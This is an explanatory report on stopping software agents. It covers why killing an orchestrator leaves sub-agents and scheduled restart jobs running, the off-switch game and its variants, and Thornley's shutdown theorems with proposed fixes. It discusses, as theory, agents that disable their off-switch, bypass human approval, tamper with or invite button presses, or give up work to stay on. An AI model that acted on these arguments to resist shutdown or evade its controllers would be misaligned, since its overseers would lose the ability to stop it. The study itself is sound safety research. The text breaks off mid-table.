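# Switching off software agents: what shutdown designs assume about detection, change and override

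## What it takes to switch off a software agent

A software agent is an artificial intelligence model together with the program, credentials and stored state that let it act on computer systems over many steps. Businesses use such agents to write code, process documents and answer customers. An off-switch is any mechanism a controller uses to end an agent's activity. The controller is the person, organisation or process entitled to stop the agent. For some machines, a button is nearly enough. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) starts with the escalator, where the danger is in plain view, anyone nearby may press the button, and pressing it ordinarily makes the riders safer. A software agent has no single place for such a button. Its parts may run on machines belonging to several firms, and it can start work that continues without it.

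### The parts of an agent

A software agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The agent program is conventional software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides this software into a "harness", which runs the agent's working loop, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory. In the loop, the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Under the paper's definition, a system without such a loop is not an agent.

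Suppose the task is to send an e-mail. The model only produces text requesting that a certain message be sent to a certain address. The agent program then reads the request, logs in to the mail account and sends the message. Perez concludes that output in which a model resists its own shutdown likewise does nothing until the program executes it, and that because the program is ordinary software, ordinary measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it.

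The separation between model and program protects the controller only while the program's permissions prevent it from interfering with the stop mechanism. An agent program with permission to run any command will also run one that deletes the stop script, and it will be working as its designers intended when it does.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let the agent use an account or service. Stored state is whatever the agent has saved, such as notes, task lists, conversation history and changed settings, and a stopped agent can resume from it. In *Quine* (2026), a design in which every agent is an operating-system process (a running program), agents routinely save their progress, restart with an empty context and continue the same task. An agent that can restart itself this way can also restart after somebody else has stopped it, if the saved state and some means of launching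 it survive.

Scheduled jobs and sub-agents also lie outside the loop. A scheduled job is an instruction left with an operating system or cloud service to run something at a set time or when a condition is met. A sub-agent is an agent with its own loop that receives work from another agent, called the orchestrator. In *Quine*, the orchestrator can wait for a sub-agent to finish or leave it working in the background. Reid and colleagues report that coding tools already use this arrangement to work on several sub-tasks at once, but they found in mid-2026 that companies had not yet linked agents across different business functions.

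### Stopping the model, the agent or the activity

People may mean different things by switching off "the AI". One is stopping the model, which cuts off its output to the many users who share it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Stopping the model does not stop the agent program, which keeps running and may still be waiting on actions it has already requested.

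Stopping an agent means breaking its loop, most simply by ending the agent program. The model stays available to everyone else, and the same program can start again on another machine. Stopping the activity takes more, because it includes everything the agent set going. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article about testing AI systems without causing harm outside the test, lists what may outlast an agent: delegated work, scheduled actions, programs that run independently, and saved instructions that later affect other agents.

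Perez counts at least six places where a controller might intervene: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. None of them is enough to stop the agent completely. If a controller cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Cutting the electricity stops only the local machines, and it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need. The places also belong to different parties, including the model's provider, the business that deployed the agent, a cloud company and an electricity supplier.

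Commercial products tend to intervene at one point in the system and let the operator choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agent needs. This can be very effective if every harmful act the agent could take requires a login, but the agent program may keep running, and blocking credentials doesn't stop work that no longer needs them.

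### The steps of a stop

One person can stop an escalator in a second or two, but stopping a software agent takes several steps, and any one of them can fail while the others succeed.

The controller first has to find the agents, by learning that they exist and where their parts run. Then the controller, or a monitor (a process that observes agents and raises an alarm or triggers a stop), has to recognise that they are doing harm. Both steps rest on **detectability**, the assumption that the controller can find every relevant agent and recognise harmful behaviour in time. One step can succeed without the other. When agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face recognised the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents they were. An operator may also know where an assistant is running but miss the harm, because the assistant drifts away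 from its task through steps that each look reasonable.

Somebody must then decide to stop the agent. Perez's examples from older technology suggest that this step can fail even when people have the means to act. Pilots have the means and the duty to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so in only about 3% of cases. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later. The decision to stop depends on authority, evidence and nerve, which no property of the machine supplies.

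Once somebody decides to stop an agent, the command has to reach a part of the system that will carry it out. This step relies on **controller override**, the assumption that a stop command takes effect whatever the agent outputs or prefers. Ending the agent program from outside its loop satisfies this assumption if the agent has no way to interfere. Typing "please stop now" into the agent's conversation does not, because the words are only more input for the model, which may or may not respond by finishing. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) belongs to a separate line of theory about deference, an agent's choice to leave the off-switch working and let the controller decide. Deference would make override less necessary but would not provide it, because override depends on the controls around the agent.

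Halting the activity depends on **mutability**, the assumption that the controller can still halt or alter the parts of the agent that keep the activity going. Mutability is easy to confuse with override, but one can fail without the other. For example, an agent program may obey a stop command instantly after ordering a payment that the bank will not return. The override worked, but mutability failed because no one can reverse the payment.

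Halting must also leave the system in a safe state, one where it can stay halted without causing further harm. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can release heat and pressure that the running process contained. Stopping a software agent halfway through moving a customer database poses a milder version of the same problem. Lu adds that if an agent runs a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops.

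The last step is to check that nothing is still running. Lu assigns this to an independent verifier, which looks for running processes, pending tasks and permissions that still work, and keeps its records where the agents cannot alter them. This step is promising because checking can be much easier than understanding. A verifier can find an agent's process on the list of running processes without tracing how the agent planned to solve a problem. But the verifier has to look everywhere an agent might be running, so this step also depends on detectability. A verifier that inspects four servers will report a clean stop even if a sub-agent is still running on a fifth.

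This report uses detectability, mutability and controller override to organise the subject, but they are not an established taxonomy. Perhaps the closest thing to one is in *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Most of these fit the three assumptions. Rapid or imperceptible change defeats detectability, and a system that can defend itself threatens override. Robustness, in the essay's sense of having no single point of failure, means the controller has to locate each point and then deal with it. Expansionism, the tendency to copy and grow, adds more points. Dependence fits less well. When people rely on a system, switching it off harms them and gives them a reason to object, even if the controller can easily find, command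 and halt it. The three assumptions do not capture this problem, which concerns the decision to switch the system off and its safe state.

### An orchestrator with twelve sub-agents and three scheduled jobs

Stopping an agent may not stop the activity it has started. In an invented example, a wholesaler uses an orchestrator to chase unpaid invoices. The orchestrator has divided the customers into twelve groups and given each group to a sub-agent, which runs as a separate background process with its own connection to the model and its own keys to the company's mail and accounts. It has also left three jobs with the server's scheduler. One posts a batch of reminder letters at 18:00, and another sends a copy of the customer ledger to a debt-collection firm at 02:00. The third checks every five minutes whether the orchestrator is running and restarts it if it isn't. Engineers routinely write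 such scripts to keep services running through crashes.

At 17:40 an employee notices that the agents are demanding ten times what customers owe, and ends the orchestrator's process.

| Part | After the orchestrator's process ends | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Stopped, for five minutes at most | The employee ended this process and no other |
| Twelve sub-agents | All still running | Each has its own process, loop, keys and connection to the model |
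| Letters at 18:00 | Will go out | The scheduler holds the job, and the keys still work |
| Ledger copy at 02:00 | Will go out | The scheduler holds this job too |
| Restart job | Runs, and launches a new orchestrator | The missing process is its trigger |
| E-mails already handed to the mail system | Will arrive | The mail system no longer needs the agent |
| Saved task list | Intact | Ending a process does not erase its files |

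The employee has stopped only one of the sixteen things that were running or waiting to run, and by 17:45 it is running again. If the saved task list does not show which groups already have a sub-agent, the new orchestrator may launch twelve more. There would then be twenty-eight things to stop, with two sub-agents writing to every customer.

Engineers call sub-agents like the twelve original ones orphans because they keep running after whatever started them has stopped. The problem is much older than language models. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the control commands in agent frameworks (the ready-made software on which developers build agent programs), equates it with the orphaned computations of remote procedure calls, a forty-year-old technique for running a routine on another computer. Some programming systems have long had systematic ways to end a task along with everything beneath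 it. The frameworks that *Stop Means Stop* measured lack them, so whether a cancel command works depends on the environment that hosts the framework.

The framework's own cancel command might have worked somewhat better for the employee. *Airlock* (2026) compares what these commands do in current products. A2A, a protocol agents use to exchange tasks, lets an operator cancel a single task but has no command to cancel all tasks at once, and cancellation is an attempt whose "success is not guaranteed". In OpenAI's Agents SDK, cancelling a run interrupts tools that pause and hand back control as they work, but not tools that hold control until they finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages keep working after a cancellation. These are documented behaviours of normal software, with no resistance from any model, and they would be enough to leave several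 of the wholesaler's sub-agents running.

Lu's procedure for a coordinated shutdown does better because it begins with a record of everything the agent started. The employee, or a shutdown program acting for the company, would first disable the restart job, because losing the orchestrator triggers it. The next steps would be to disable the other two jobs, stop the orchestrator and the twelve sub-agents, and revoke the sub-agents' keys. Some designs are meant to automate part of this process. They pass a shutdown signal down to every sub-agent, or give each one a lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless the controller renews it.

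One argument for revoking the keys first is that, with twenty minutes to go before the letters leave, a single revocation might disable all the sub-agents and both outgoing jobs at once. But every other program using the same keys would also stop working, and the employee may hesitate if payroll is among them. Good records make it possible to stop only the affected work, which Lu observes is harder when records are incomplete. An incomplete record can also undercount what is running. If one sub-agent has launched a helper of its own, the record lists twelve sub-agents while the server is running thirteen, so the final check has to cover the server as well as the record.

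These measures cannot undo some of the harm. Customers who received a false demand before 17:40 still have it, and someone at the company will have to write to them. If nobody had noticed until the next morning, the debt-collection firm would already have the ledger, and only that firm could delete it.

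## The off-switch game and what it takes for granted

Controller override has to work whatever the agent prefers. Theorists of deference start from the agent's preferences instead, and ask whether an agent that could disable its off-switch would have any reason to leave it alone. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even an agent indifferent to its own survival has a reason to resist shutdown, because it usually can't reach its goal once it is off. He was objecting to the view, held by some people, that a machine will resist only if somebody programs it with a survival instinct. Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee and can't do so once it is off.

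Russell and his colleagues Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel turned this dispute into a small mathematical game. *The Off-Switch Game*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2017, proves that an agent can do better by leaving its switch working. The proof is short, and most of the later argument is about when it applies.

### The three moves

The game has one human and one agent, and the agent is considering one action. The action is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative. If the agent is off, the value is 0. The human knows U, but the agent doesn't, because people can't write down everything they want. The agent does have beliefs about how likely each value of U is, and it aims to make the human's result as good as possible.

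The agent moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human what it proposes to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

| Agent's move | Result if the human would permit the action | Result if she would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
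| Wait | U | 0 |

### Why waiting pays

Suppose the human chooses correctly, permitting the action when U is positive and stopping it when U is negative. Waiting then brings the larger of U and 0, written max(U,0). An agent that decides alone has to choose before it knows U. It can act and get the average value of U, written E[U], or switch itself off and get 0. The best it can do is therefore max(E[U],0).

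Whatever value U takes, max(U,0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average can't be lower than the average of U, then, and can't be lower than 0 either:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

So waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over acting is the expected loss that the human prevents, and its advantage over switching off is the expected gain from the actions she allows. If the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, both advantages are above zero and waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

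In an invented case, U is +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 - 4 = 2. If the agent waits, the human blocks the bad action and allows the good one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A very confident agent can still have a reason to wait. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. The advantage of waiting has fallen from 4 to 0.1, and it disappears when the agent becomes certain.

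Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a standard theorem about information, which holds that free evidence can't make a decision worse on average. The human's answer is evidence about the sign of U. A switch triggered at random, for example by lightning, would supply no such evidence. In the first case above, if the human decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 2, or 1, and the agent would do better to act.

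### A human who makes mistakes

People sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now brings +10 with probability 0.6(1 - e) and -10 with probability 0.4e, for an expected value of 6 - 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so the agent waits only if e is below 0.4. With a 10% error rate, waiting is worth 5. With a 50% error rate, the human is again choosing at random, and waiting is worth 1.

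The threshold of 0.4 equals the agent's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the stakes are equal on both sides and the action looks more likely good than bad, the agent defers only to someone who errs less often than it would. An agent that is 99% sure stops deferring once the human's error rate passes 1%. An agent that is completely sure has no reason to defer to a human who ever errs. *The Off-Switch Game* proves this last result as a corollary of its main theorem.

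This agent can have a reason to disable the switch only if the human sometimes blocks good actions. If her only mistakes are to let bad actions through, waiting is worth 6 - 4e, which is never less than the 2 the agent would get by bypassing her. If her only mistakes are to block good actions, waiting is worth 6 - 6e, and the agent bypasses her once she blocks more than two-thirds of them.

A fixed error rate is cruder than the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use. Their "noisily rational" human permits the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(-U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. She makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β at 10, for example, she errs about 27% of the time when the action is worth 10 or -10, and about 48% of the time when it is worth 1 or -1. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of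 waiting over the better alternative is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) - |μ| × (probability that she overrules the agent)

Responsiveness here means how much more likely the human is to permit the action as the action gets better. The agent's uncertainty and the human's good judgement favour waiting. The agent has less reason to wait if it starts with a strong opinion that the human often overrules. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's job is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it drives.

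*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lets the human's choice depend on U in any way, which includes the fixed error rate as one case. Milli and three of the same group argue, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts, that an agent that acts on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows each instruction literally. This is reassuring only if the agent has inferred those preferences correctly.

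A designer can strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by making it less sure what people want, but too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game where a designer builds an agent for an unknown customer, and the agent receives a noisy estimate of what the customer wants. The agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, it deferred more but did less useful work. The loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose among, because an agent with no idea what the customer wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

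### A switch that barely works

In the game, pressing the switch always stops the agent. The following extension, made for this report as an illustration, drops that assumption but keeps the numbers of the first case. In it, the human never blocks a good action. A bad action is stopped only if somebody notices it (probability d, for detectability), it can still be halted (probability m, for mutability), and the command to stop prevails (probability o, for override). These three events are assumed to be independent.

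A bad action then goes ahead with probability 1 - dmo. Waiting is worth 6 - 4(1 - dmo), or 2 + 4dmo.

| d, m and o, each | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 4.92 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.004 | 2 |

The agent waits in every row, including the last, where 999 bad actions in 1,000 go ahead anyway. A failed stop leaves the human no worse off than if the agent had acted without asking, so even a tiny chance of a successful stop makes waiting worthwhile. In all these failures the human lets a bad action through, which, as described above, does not remove the agent's incentive to wait.

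A developer who watches an agent propose its actions, wait for approval and never touch the switch could therefore learn almost nothing about d, m or o. The test would show that the agent is willing to be stopped, but the developer has to test the switch, preferably while the agent is acting, to find out whether anybody can stop it.

The condition of the switch can also influence the agent's choice. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, but suppose it lowers the payoff by 0.01, perhaps because it delays the work. In the last row, waiting is now worth 1.994, and the agent acts at once. In the other rows it still waits. So when waiting carries a penalty, a better switch gives the agent more reason to leave it alone, and neglecting the switch can remove that reason. This calculation also assumes, for convenience, that the three probabilities are independent. An agent that is hard to notice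 may also be hard to halt, and then multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer.

### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024; AAAI conference, 2025) lets each player see only part of the situation. The human is still perfectly rational, and both players still want the same result.

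In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code made for 1.0 or modern code made for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
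|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | -1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average result is -1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average over the four equally likely situations.

In a better plan, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The pair now also collects the +3 that she would have blocked. The first plan already included the -1 on version 2.0, so the change adds no loss and the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal plan, so the best available behaviour includes bypassing a perfectly rational human half the time.

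This happens because each player knows something the other doesn't. If the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, the agent can always defer without loss, even when neither sees the whole situation. The original game is a special case of this. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer.

Telling the human more, a natural remedy, can make the agent wait for her less often. In a variant with three equally likely versions, code of type A is worth +1 on version 1.0, -2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0, while type B is worth -5, +3 and +3. When the human sees only the first digit of her version, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and agrees on 2.0. The agent then does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, she can also agree on 1.1, which gains the +3 from type B. But if the agent still waited with type A, she would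 refuse only on version 1.0, where that code is worth +1, so the agent does better to run type A without asking. The average rises to 4/3, and the agent now waits only with type B.

Withholding information from the agent can also backfire by making it ask less often. In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks first unless there are many, but one that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few.

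An agent that can tell the human everything it has seen can always defer to the human, but one that can report only part of it may do better by sometimes acting without asking. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent may see any of three things. When it can't send an informative message, it does best by always deferring, for an average payoff of 7.5. When it can choose between two messages, it does best by using them to separate two of the three observations and acting without asking on the third, for an average of 9.75. The third observation can be made as common as one likes, so a single extra message can take the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring. With three messages, it can go back to always deferring.

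One explanation for these results is that the agent conveys information by waiting. In the file example, a human who knows the agent's plan can infer from its question that the code is modern. Extra information or an extra message changes which question is most useful, and sometimes the most useful plan includes fewer questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same reversals occur with the more-informed human and the less-informed assistant even when the human ignores what the agent's waiting reveals.

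Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to object even if the agent avoids the switch only when this raises the payoff, because the payoff may leave out part of what the human wants. For example, she might accept a somewhat worse average payoff in exchange for making the decisions herself. I would add that an organisation auditing its agents can't tell a well-judged bypass from a badly judged one by looking at the bypass alone. The researchers prove only that games with these properties exist, and leave open how often they occur in real work.

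### Neth's two objections

The philosopher Sven Neth raises a different objection to the result in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). He argues that agents might not value learning and, even if they do, might not learn what people want.

The first objection concerns the comparison with free information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability. Neth doubts that real agents will meet either condition. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent built on one of them may refuse evidence that might mislead it. An agent that can't assign precise probabilities may also refuse evidence. Conditionalisation is too hard to compute in general, so a real agent could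 only approximate it, and a sufficiently sophisticated agent would know this about itself. If there is any chance, however small, that an agent will update wrongly, then in some situation it should turn down free information.

Neth shows only that the guarantee fails for such agents in "some situation", which might hardly ever occur. His second objection doesn't depend on unusual agents, and I think it is more serious.

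In a story Russell told, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Suppose Rob believes that the booking's value to her lies anywhere from -10 to 90 with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if she always answers truthfully. But her answer might be misleading, because the line is noisy, or she is lying, or she doesn't know her own mind. If the probability of that exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. In Russell's original version the value lies between -40 and 60, and asking is better unless her answers are misleading more than about 31% of the time. The threshold is higher there because Rob starts out less confident that Alice would want the booking.

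All of Good's conditions hold in this example, so Rob still values learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself, listening would never hurt. With misleading answers 2% of the time, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said and lose nothing by asking. But deferring means giving up that final choice, which is why it can do more harm than good.

The arithmetic isn't new, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a confident agent stops deferring to an unreliable human. Their guarantee covered only a human who chooses correctly. The game appealed to designers because the agent would defer while it learned, so they wouldn't have to write down the right goal in advance. Neth adds that once the human's answers can mislead, deference depends on the agent's starting beliefs about what people want, and specifying those correctly is presumably just as hard as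 specifying the goal.

Neth considers several replies. One is that Rob is right not to ask when Alice is unreliable. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable, but an agent with strange beliefs would follow the same reasoning to a terrible result. Another is to build agents that ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth answers that they would be poor at any task that requires an accurate picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. A third is to avoid building agents that are sensitive to risk. He answers that many people are sensitive to risk and may want their agents to be the same.

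The most practical reply is that the agent might rarely fail to defer. Neth answers that one failure could be irreversible, and that people make misleading statements about their own preferences too often for anyone to assume failures will be few. He is right that this rules out the proof of safety the game's defenders hoped for. But for an agent that books hotels, usually deferring may be adequate, provided that somebody also maintains a stop mechanism the agent can't reach.

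### One agent, one human, one visible proposal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered the game as a simplification, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it reasonably leaves things out. But several of the omissions matter for software agents.

The agent in the game already wants what the human wants and is only unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. Later utility designs that extend the game, such as the one in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), start from the same aim. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The theorem describes what an ideal agent would have reason to do, so it does not predict what a language model will do when an employee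 tries to stop it.

In the game, the switch is also the agent's only source of information about the human's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there are other sources, the agent may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead. An office assistant with access to years of its employer's e-mail has plenty of other evidence of what its employer wants.

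The off-switch game has only one round, and the agent faces no penalty for waiting. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if human feedback also carries no penalty. An agent that takes thousands of steps a day can't ask about each one without overburdening the person who answers. A single round also gives the agent no chance to learn from being stopped, which separate work on safe interruptibility addresses.

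The game also assumes that there is one agent and one human, that the human can see what is proposed, and that the switch works. None of these four assumptions holds for the wholesaler's invoice system from the previous section. One sub-agent waiting for approval does not stop the other eleven. Several people have a say, and they may disagree about whether to revoke the keys. Even if each sub-agent did submit its work for approval, the proposal would probably read "send reminders to group seven" and would not show that the amounts were ten times too high. The switch fails because of the restart job, which is an ordinary script with no beliefs about what the employee wants, so making the agents more uncertain would not change what the script does.

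## Designing agents that accept shutdown

In the off-switch game, an agent leaves its switch alone because the human's decision is useful to it. That reason disappears when the agent is confident and the human is unreliable, so several theorists have looked for agents that will stop even when they expect the human to be wrong. Perez reviewed about 130 sources on stopping AI and concluded that engineers had made real progress on agents' resistance to shutdown, but found no robust solution.

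Much of this work starts from the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues posed in 2015. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is hard to build. In these theorems, an agent "prefers" something if it chooses as if it preferred it, so the results don't depend on whether machines want anything.

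### Thornley's three theorems

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The options differ in nothing else. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes and 90% if it invites a press. An agent that prefers to keep running will interfere, because this raises its chance of running from 50% to 90%. An agent that prefers to be off will invite the press, because this raises its chance of being off by the same amount.

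Thornley needs six conditions to prove this:

- The agent's preference between two prospects stays the same when other options appear.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a better chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks equally.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

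The last condition looks like the easiest to break, since a developer could train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could tell whether the training had worked. Penalising the agent for blocking the button may teach it to avoid only that method, and there are many others, such as persuading people not to press it. The dislike may also be strong enough to last throughout testing but too weak to stop the agent when it meets an unusually good opportunity.

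The first theorem matters only if the agent cares whether somebody presses the button. The second shows why a useful agent usually will care. It adds a condition called completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's example is an agent that can discover from zero to five facts, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must then prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent is indifferent in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left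 alone.

Tampering takes time and resources, and the third theorem is about how much the agent would give up to stay on. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires only modest patience. Suppose also that, after finding 50 facts, it is indifferent between shutting down and running for one more step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down, so it will give up all 50 facts to stay on for the second step.

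A more patient agent will sacrifice more to influence whether it is shut down. Developers could make the agent impatient by discounting later rewards, but an agent that cares only about its next step can't do much useful work. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent more useful but also harder to shut down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorems describe an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told. A request can change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will not regard obeying a request and evading it as equally good. Such an agent needs no special training to violate Thornley's condition about tampering.

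The first effect relies on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, and it weakens in the same way when the agent doubts the person's judgement. The second assumes that the agent already cares what people want. Thorstad finds it plausible that an agent would care enough to stop when people emphatically warn it of an existential catastrophe, the only case his paper covers. The wholesaler whose agent sends wrong invoices needs it to stop over a much less serious problem.

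### Preferences between runs of equal length

Thornley's own suggestion, still in progress in 2024, is to give up completeness. The agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths.

Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. Somebody who can't decide between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds £100 to its offer. If they had been exactly indifferent, the £100 would have settled it. Likewise, adding one more fact to the long run no longer makes the agent prefer that run to the short one, so the second theorem fails. The third theorem fails too. When two runs last equally long, the agent still prefers 101 facts later to 50 now, but it has no preference between either of these runs and one that ends sooner, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to stay on.

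Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in 2026, as Thorstad describes. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game last longer. The researchers used a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST) to teach them to vary the length of their runs.

They then scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is highest when every available length is equally likely. Its formula, where p is the probability of each length, is

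Neutrality = -Σ p log₂ p

With two possible run lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collected relative to the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful in this sense and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose the best short run yields 1 coin and the best long run yields 2. An ordinary agent always prolongs the game and collects 2. A neutral agent prolongs it half the time and averages 1.5, yet still gets a perfect usefulness score. If the long run yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5. With two lengths it can never lose more than half the coins, but with ten equally likely lengths it could lose almost 90%. Cullen and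 colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Some of this loss is intended, because the training is supposed to prevent agents that would do anything to run longer. The loss matters more for an agent whose job is to stay on, such as one that watches a network overnight. The result is also odd from the controller's point of view, because the neutral agent no longer prefers longer runs but still presses the button that postpones its shutdown in about half its runs.

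### Why a fixed penalty is never large enough

A more obvious approach is to keep ordinary preferences and attach a very large penalty to disobeying a stop command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, argues that this can't make the duty to stop absolute.

Penalizing an agent for ignoring a shutdown command is equivalent to giving it a bonus for obeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 to the agent and the bonus is 11. The agent will abandon one task to get the bonus. If it has three tasks left, carrying on may be worth 30, and the bonus is too small. A bonus of 31 would be too small for four tasks. Enough remaining tasks will outweigh any bonus the designer chooses.

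An infinite bonus is no better, because the agent also earns it when it is told to keep running and does so. Good work is then worth infinity plus 5 and poor work infinity plus 3. These values are equal, so the agent has no reason to do the work well.

Benavoli and colleagues propose comparing options on obedience first, and on tasks only when obedience is equal. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. No number of tasks can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still tell good work from poor.

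They also recommend building in this top layer by hand, because an agent could easily learn the wrong rule from examples. If the training data record whether people preferred the agent on or off but not what they had told it to do, the agent will learn whichever preference was more common. It may then resist shutdown when people want it, or shut down when nobody has asked it to.

Strict priority can cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a rule about shutdown is safer because "shut down when told" is relatively clear, provided that people have prepared a safe state for the system to stop in. Even so, an agent that put its chance of obeying above everything else could spend all its time checking that it hadn't missed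 a command. The researchers leave open how to implement the design.

### Five ranked goals

Nayebi works out a more detailed version in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026). Soares and colleagues used "corrigible" to describe an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, called utility heads, and maximises their weighted sum. The weights in this table are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of his first theorem if the low-impact penalty is always 0 or 1.

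| Head | What it rewards | Range of score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|
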